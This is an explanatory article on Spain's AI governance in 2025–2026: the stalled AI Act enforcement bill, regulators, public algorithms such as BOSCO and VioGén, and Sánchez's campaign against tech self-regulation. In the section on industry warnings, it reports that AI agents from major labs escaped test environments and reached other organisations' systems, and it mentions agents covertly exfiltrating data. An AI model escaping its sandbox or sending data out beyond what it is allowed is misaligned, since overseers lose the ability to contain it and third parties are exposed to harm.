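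The bans have been law since February 2025, and a victim of a prohibited system can rely on them in court. But Spain has not set penalties for breaking them, and its constitution does not allow punishment for conduct that was not an offence at the time. If a company used a prohibited system in 2025 and stopped in 2026, Spain cannot use a later law to fine it for that under the AI Act.

### The data protection agency

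Until parliament acts, the AEPD is probably the Spanish regulator with the most power over AI. It enforces the EU's data protection regulation, under which fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover. Most AI systems that harm individuals use their personal data, so the AEPD can often act without the AI Act. In 2021 it fined the supermarket chain Mercadona €2.5 million for a facial recognition system meant to spot people whom a court had banned from its shops.

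Data protection law and the AI rules would overlap in CV screening, for example. If a company lets software reject applicants with no real human involvement, the AEPD can already investigate under data protection law. Under the bill, AESIA would also have checked whether the developer had tested the software for bias and made human oversight possible. The AEPD would have enforced both laws against a shop that used facial recognition cameras, but the judicial council would have supervised police use of them under the AI Act. If an authority's decision might affect another authority's powers, the bill required it to ask that authority for a report, which was due within ten working days.

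ElHuffPost's *Así es la ley con la que el Gobierno quiere regular* (2026) reported in June that the bill worried the top data protection authority, and quoted a warning that society "must be vigilant". The text offers some grounds for worry. Between the two versions, the AEPD lost supervision of police systems, including the ban on predicting that someone will commit a crime from their profile alone. It would also have gained a large new job in private biometrics, for which the bill provided no budget.

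### The state's own algorithms

López presented the bill as a step towards algorithmic transparency. One chapter went beyond what the Act requires. Each state body would appoint an AI delegate, a permanent employee with technical and legal knowledge, to advise on projects and on assessments of discrimination. The government would also keep an inventory of the AI systems used in administrative procedures, including those that are not high-risk.

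The inventory had to show only who supplied a system, who used it and which category it belonged to. It left out systems for defence, national security, critical infrastructure, cybersecurity and fraud detection, as well as anything covered by the exceptions in the transparency law. It did not apply to regional or local governments, which run most of Spain's hospitals, schools and social services. The bill left the details to a later decree and set no deadline for it.

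BOSCO is the program used to determine which poorer households qualify for a discount on their electricity bills. Civio found that it was rejecting people entitled to the discount and asked for the source code. The government refused, and lower courts accepted its arguments about intellectual property and security, but the Supreme Court ruled for Civio in September 2025. The judgment gives citizens a claim to see how a program applies the law to them, which is much more than the name of its supplier.

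BOSCO might not have appeared in the inventory, because it applies fixed rules that people wrote, and the AI Act's definition of AI does not cover such software. This makes no difference to applicants, since a simple program can wrongly refuse them a discount just as a neural network can.

Eight months after the judgment, the government sent Congress a bill that took the opposite approach on taxes. One of its final provisions would have made the algorithms and AI systems used against tax fraud confidential, even from the taxpayers they select, wherever disclosure could make evasion easier. The tax agency has a fair argument for confidentiality, because people who know exactly what triggers an inspection can avoid it. But the provision included no independent check on whether the secrecy was necessary, and a taxpayer repeatedly selected by mistake would have had trouble finding out why.

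VioGén is a harder case because mistakes can lead to deaths. The interior ministry has used the system since 2007 to estimate the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again. Police officers fill in a questionnaire, and the system calculates a risk level, which determines how much protection the woman gets. Officers can raise the level if they disagree with it. Some women have been killed after the system rated their risk as low. Their deaths are a strong reason for outside scrutiny, though they do not prove that officers would have judged better without the system.

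Under the Act, AI is high-risk when the police use it to assess someone's risk of becoming a victim of crime. VioGén is a scored questionnaire, so whether it meets the Act's definition of AI is debatable. If it does, the judicial council would have supervised it under the 2026 bill. The interior ministry could probably have kept it out of the inventory by invoking the transparency law's exception for public security.

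The council could not have fined the ministry either. When a public body broke the rules, the supervisor would declare the breach, issue a warning and order corrections. The Act permits this, and a fine that one part of the state pays to another achieves little. But the bill therefore relied on publicity and orders to control the state, yet exempted many of the state's most sensitive systems from the inventory.

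### The Digital Omnibus and the ban on sexual deepfakes

While the bill was waiting for its second cabinet vote, the EU was amending the law the bill was meant to enforce. On 7 May 2026, negotiators agreed on the Digital Omnibus, which adds to the list of prohibited practices and postpones the rules for high-risk systems.

The new ban covers AI systems that produce sexual deepfakes. It followed the scandal over Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, which had generated nude images of real women and minors. The Ministerio para la Transformación Digital says the ban was a Spanish initiative, backed by France, that had won over the other governments by mid-March. This is the ministry's own account, and members of the European Parliament were also pressing for a ban. Still, the ban is Spain's clearest success in shaping the Act since its 2023 presidency.

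The ban also fills a gap in the original Act, which required people to label deepfakes. A label does not help a woman whose classmates are sharing a fake nude of her. The new rule makes it illegal to offer or use tools that make such images.

Under the same agreement, the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI inside regulated products such as medical devices, the date moves from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Supporters of the delay argued that companies could not comply while the technical standards were unfinished. When López presented the bill nineteen days after the agreement, he called Spain a world leader in regulating AI. In its press note, his ministry claimed credit for the ban but did not mention the delay.

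The delay makes the loss of the Spanish bill less damaging. A company that sells hiring software, for example, does not yet have to meet the high-risk requirements, and the incoming government has about a year to pass a law before those requirements apply. The delay does not cover the practices that the Act has banned since February 2025.

Even if Congress had passed the bill as it stood, Spain could not have fined anyone for breaking the ban on sexual deepfakes that it had promoted. The bill let the cabinet choose a supervisor for new prohibitions, with AESIA as the default, but its article on prohibited practices listed only the eight original bans and attached fines only to those. The next bill will have to add sexual deepfakes to that list.

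## Sánchez's public case against self-regulation, 2025 to 2026

While his ministers drafted penalties for companies that break the AI Act, Sánchez made a broader case against self-regulation in speeches, mostly abroad. He said that a few very rich men control technologies everyone depends on, and that governments should not trust them to set their own limits. He made this argument first about social media and later about AI, and that order helps explain which risks he emphasises.

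### Davos and the "technocaste"

In January 2025, the month Donald Trump returned to the White House, Sánchez said in a speech in Madrid that a "tecnocasta" (technocaste) was using its power over social networks to control public debate across the West, and that people had to rebel. Crónica Económica took this as a clear reference to businessmen such as Elon Musk, the owner of X and then a prominent ally of Trump.

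Days later, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he accused the platforms' owners of wanting political power as well as economic power, according to The Diplomat in Spain's *Sánchez announces in Davos his three proposals to the EU* (2025). He also turned his earlier complaint into three requests to the EU. He wanted every account tied to a verified identity through the European digital identity wallet, an app for proving who you are, although people could still post under a nickname. He also wanted regulators to examine the algorithms that decide what users see, and chief executives to be held personally responsible when their platforms broke the law, much as a restaurant owner is held responsible for food poisoning.

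The request about algorithms was the mildest, because the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, already lets the Commission demand explanations of how they work. The identity proposal was far more intrusive, because a nickname that hides a user from other users gives little protection from a government that can find out the name behind it. On personal liability, the Digital Services Act allows fines on companies of up to 6% of their worldwide turnover but does not penalise the people who run them.

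### A minimum age of 16

On 3 February 2026, at the World Governments Summit in Dubai, Sánchez announced plans for Spanish law, having previously made requests to the EU. Platforms would have to keep out children under 16, using real age checks instead of a box to tick. Executives would be criminally liable if they failed to remove illegal or hateful content, and manipulating an algorithm to amplify illegal content would become an offence. The government would also measure how much each platform contributed to hatred and polarisation, and would ask prosecutors to look into Grok, TikTok and Instagram.

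Musk called him a tyrant and a traitor. Pavel Durov, the founder of Telegram, messaged the app's users in Spain to warn that the measures could turn the country into a surveillance state. Sánchez replied in Bilbao with a line that Spaniards often attribute to *Don Quixote*, although it isn't in the book: "Let the techno-oligarchs bark, Sancho, it's a sign that we're riding". The Diplomat in Spain's *Sánchez responds to Musk and Durov* (2026) adds that the Popular Party claimed to have proposed limits for minors before he did, and that Sumar, his junior coalition partner, wanted the government to leave X and Telegram.

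Fundación Sistema (2026), a foundation close to the Socialists, accused several of these owners of using their networks to run a campaign of insults and lies against Sánchez. That is a partisan account, but Durov's message did illustrate Sánchez's complaint, because few other businessmen can send their opinion of a proposed law to millions of phones so quickly.

Still, Durov had a point, and the joke about Sancho Panza does not answer it. To keep out a fifteen-year-old, a platform has to check everyone's age, including adults'. There are technical ways to prove that someone is over 16 without revealing their name, which would solve much of the privacy problem, but the Davos plan to link accounts to identities would bring it back. Criminal liability would also give executives a reason to delete lawful posts, since they would risk prosecution for leaving up a hateful post but face no penalty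 for deleting a lawful one.

The government planned to introduce the age limit through a bill on protecting minors online that it had sent to Congress in 2025. Any bill that Congress had not passed when it was dissolved in October 2026 lapsed. Sánchez's most tangible result in this area came through the EU, which banned AI tools that make sexual deepfakes.

### The same argument in New Delhi and at the UN

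Sixteen days after Dubai, Sánchez applied the argument to AI at the India AI Impact Summit, the fourth in a series of government summits that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. According to González (2026), in *Sánchez calls in New Delhi for “an inclusive global framework”*, he warned of an "extreme concentration" of digital technology and asked for worldwide rules through the United Nations. The official transcript, *Intervención del Presidente del Gobierno, Pedro Sánchez, en el plenario* (2026), also records him saying that Spain wanted to be at the forefront of the technology.

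Sánchez said the OECD recognised Spain as a leader in using AI in public administration, El Cronista reported. But five months earlier his government had lost the BOSCO case over keeping software code secret, so its record on the state's own software was more mixed than he suggested.

He also said that military AI was here to stay but had to comply with international law. Earlier that month, Spain had hosted the third international summit on the responsible use of military AI, in A Coruña. Only about 35 of the 85 governments attending signed the summit's declaration, and the United States and China did not, which suggests how hard it would be to agree on worldwide rules.

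Spain has been more effective at the UN itself. With Costa Rica, it steered the 2025 negotiations that created an independent scientific panel on AI and a regular global dialogue between governments. In *Intervención del Presidente del Gobierno, Pedro Sánchez, en el evento Diálogo Global* (2025), Sánchez called the launch in New York that September a momentous point in the UN's history. The panel's forty experts first met in the Spanish Congress on 22 April 2026, where he asked for AI "governed by common rules for all", according to La Moncloa's *UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The panel can't write such rules. Its job is closer to helping governments understand what is happening, as he described it in his *Speech by the President of the Government of Spain* (2026).

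At the Mobile World Congress, the phone industry's annual trade fair in Barcelona, Sánchez had sounded much more like a promoter of AI. At the 2024 edition, he announced the Spanish-language model that became ALIA and said he hoped Latin American countries would join the project, El Cronista reported.

### "Self-regulation does not work"

Sánchez gave his fullest statement on AI on 21 September 2026, to employers and union officials at the Moncloa Palace in Madrid. A few hours later he flew to New York for the UN General Assembly, where he planned to discuss the same theme. *Spain's prime minister thinks the AI industry's safety warnings* (Stanciuc, 2026) outlines the speech.

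Sánchez began with William Vanderbilt, the American railway magnate who told a reporter in 1882 that he cared about his stockholders and not about the public. The reporter quoted him as saying "The public be damned", but Vanderbilt disputed the wording. Sánchez ended by saying that some business leaders still argue that regulation hurts innovation, just as they did 150 years ago.

The comparison shows that the objection is old, which does not make it wrong. The history helps Sánchez's case because the US railway network kept growing for decades after the country created a federal regulator in 1887. But that regulator could not effectively set maximum fares until 1906, and AESIA, which still lacks the power to fine, is in a similar position. His opponents can also point out that the EU postponed its own high-risk rules in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late.

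Between the two references to railways, Sánchez used the slogan "La autorregulación no funciona" (self-regulation does not work). He said he had read an interview in which one of the "techno-oligarchs" asked for trust, and that his own answer was no. He called the current situation a stampede rather than a race. According to *Sánchez pide un contrato social para la IA y advierte* (Navarro, 2026), he described AI "in a stampede and in very few hands" as the perfect cocktail for misuse.

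He also said that the incentives of the few people who control these industries will never line up with the general interest, so everyone should decide the rules (Barquín, 2026, *Sánchez se refugia ahora en la IA*). This is his best argument, and it does not depend on anyone's character. A company that spends six months testing a model can lose its customers to one that spends six weeks, even if decent people run both. But "never" is too strong, since aircraft makers and passengers both want to avoid crashes. His reasoning also applies to governments that supervise their own algorithms.

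By the time of the speech, the slogan no longer described the EU accurately. Seven weeks earlier, on 2 August 2026, the Commission had gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. It was still unclear whether the Commission would use that power against the companies Sánchez had in mind.

### Are the industry's warnings sincere?

Nine days before the speech, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay urging the industry to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk supported it the same day. The lab leaders warned that AI could soon improve on its own and escape human control, according to Reuters' *Spanish PM Sanchez says AI industry cannot be self-regulated* (2026). Without naming anyone, Sánchez said that recent statements by key figures made it hard to know what was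 true, and suggested that they might be partly intended to attract investors.

The suspicion is reasonable. Anyone who warns that a product may soon outgrow human control also tells investors that it is extraordinarily powerful. A slowdown could also benefit the leading companies if it held back their challengers.

But the warnings predate the companies. Altman wrote in early 2015, before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Amodei co-wrote a well-known paper on accidents in AI systems in 2016, five years before he founded Anthropic. Some of the most prominent warnings come from people with no AI company to promote, such as Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely. AI companies have also made admissions that are unlikely to reassure shareholders. As TIC's en la Web's *IA360 promete un contrato social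 con la IA* (2026) points out, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have acknowledged that their AI agents escaped from test environments and reached other organisations' systems.

People can believe a warning and also profit from it, and Sánchez spoke only of "part" of the aim. The remark is still strange, because his case doesn't need it. If the warnings are sincere, the argument for binding rules gets stronger, and Amodei himself had called in 2025 for a law requiring AI companies to disclose how they test for dangers. Voters who decide that the warnings are marketing may see less need for the rules Sánchez wants.

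The risks he usually talks about are concentrated power, lost jobs, harm to children and disinformation. In May 2026 he said that new technologies put "the right to a truthful reality" at risk, according to Ara's *77% of citizens demand more regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). He says much less about loss of control in the labs' sense, where a system acts against the intentions of the people running it. The closest he comes in Barquín's account of the September speech is a remark that AI without the control of "collective human intelligence" is chaos, and probably stupidity as well. That remark is about who should control the technology in a democracy, while the labs were warning that soon nobody might control it.

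Spain had already acknowledged the technical worry in November 2023, when it signed the Bletchley Declaration, which mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". By September 2026 the government's tone was inconsistent. Sánchez described a stampede that month, while the director of AESIA was telling reporters that AI was not "runaway".

### Plan IA360

Sánchez used the speech to launch Plan IA360, which La Moncloa's *Pedro Sánchez anuncia el Plan IA360 y promueve un acuerdo de país* (2026) presents as a set of concrete actions for the next twelve months. The plan's four parts are infrastructure, adoption by companies, governance and a "social contract".

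The largest piece of infrastructure is an AI gigafactory, the EU's term for a computing centre with around 100,000 advanced chips. In September it was still a proposal that depended on Spain winning EU support in a competition with other countries and on private investors providing much of the money. The plan also includes new models from the Barcelona Supercomputing Center for climate, health and energy. These look more promising than another general chatbot, because public hospitals and weather services hold data that American labs lack, and a specialised model can be useful without beating the best commercial systems at everything.

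Data centres would have to meet high environmental and energy standards, protect control over data and benefit the places that host them. Sánchez said communities would judge them by their use of water and power, and that the technology must not look like "a tool for depleting their scarce resources", as Reuters quoted him. The cabinet did regulate data centre requirements on 20 November, nine days before the election, according to La Moncloa's *El Gobierno impulsa la transición energética, la competitividad y la soberanía científica* (2026).

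For companies, the main measure is a voucher scheme worth about €600 million, which pays small firms and the self-employed as they reach set stages in adopting AI. That is twice what the 2024 strategy assigned to consultancy vouchers. The goal is for more than half of Spanish companies to use AI by 2030. In 2025, about a fifth of those with ten or more employees did, short of the quarter Sánchez aimed for in his 2020 agenda.

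TIC's en la Web, a blog for people who build websites and advise small businesses, argues that a government cannot compete for leadership in adopting AI while restraining the most advanced models. The two aims conflict less than the blog suggests, because a plumber who uses AI to write invoices does not make a frontier model more dangerous. The blog's objection about where the money goes is stronger. Most small firms rent software that runs on American models, so the vouchers would indirectly send public money to some of the companies whose owners Sánchez calls oligarchs. The blog also expects firms to choose the supplier with the best salesman over the one with proper records and a plan for when the chatbot gets something wrong. It suggests making the vouchers conditional on a minimum audit, which would be cheap and would not require a new law.

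The plan is weakest on oversight of advanced models. Sánchez promised closer supervision and stronger cyber defences against what he called "aggressive" frontier models. Under the AI Act, however, the Commission supervises those models, so most of what Spain can do alone is defensive, such as helping hospitals and ministries withstand attacks that use them. TIC's en la Web asks who would check whether the AI agent in a shop's accounting software tried to send data out last night, and finds no mechanism "with teeth" against a foreign laboratory. This is mostly right, but if the agent leaked customers' personal data, the data protection agency could investigate and fine those responsible, including a foreign company that offers its services in Spain.

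Sánchez proposes international rules to deal with foreign AI laboratories. He has a case, since no country of Spain's size could impose conditions on OpenAI by itself. But the UN has no power to inspect laboratories, and the United States, where most of the leading laboratories are, has shown little interest in giving it that power. For the next few years, his realistic option is to work through the European Commission.

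The plan would also change secondary schooling and vocational training so that students learn to use AI critically. Even TIC's en la Web likes this part, though the changes cannot achieve much in twelve months.

### The social contract talks

The fourth part began before the speech. On 2 September the economy minister, Carlos Cuerpo, told a meeting of the technology employers' association Ametic that talks with unions and employers on a "great national pact" would start within weeks, according to El Español's *El Gobierno negociará con sindicatos y patronal* (2026). On 21 September Sánchez said the talks would start in October and called the planned pact a "new social contract for AI", meant to give people security as the technology changes their work. The government wanted to involve the political parties and include limits on large technology companies, according to *Sánchez arrancará en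 octubre las negociaciones* (del Castillo, 2026). The plan also included an observatory to track AI's effects on the labour market and separate talks for individual sectors.

The Rider Law of 2021 is a good Spanish precedent for this method, because it came out of the same kind of three-way deal. TIC's en la Web wanted the new agreement to go further and include records of automated decisions, a customer's right to audit and shared liability for the firms that install AI systems. These proposals are specific enough to negotiate over, unlike most of what the government announced.

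It is unclear whether the October talks took place as planned or what they produced. Sánchez dissolved parliament at the start of that month, so the parties whose agreement he wanted were soon campaigning against each other. Unions and employers could still have reached a voluntary pact, but new legal duties like those the blog proposed would have had to wait for the next parliament.

The timing also supports the charge that the theme was a campaign issue. In August, the government published *Atlas de la IA en España* (2026), which credits public policy for Spain's high positions in AI rankings. Cuerpo's announcement followed in the first days of September, the speech three weeks later and the dissolution about two weeks after that. Barquín, writing in the conservative Libertad Digital, describes AI as a refuge for a prime minister in trouble at home. AI regulation was also popular. In a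 survey published in May 2026, 77% of respondents wanted more of it, according to Ara, although one of the bodies behind the survey belongs to the government.

Sánchez can reply that he had been making the argument since January 2025, when no election was close, and that his government had negotiated the AI Act more than a year before that. The record supports him on the argument. The twelve-month plan is harder to defend, because he launched it about ten weeks before an election he then lost, leaving Feijóo to carry out or drop nearly all of it.
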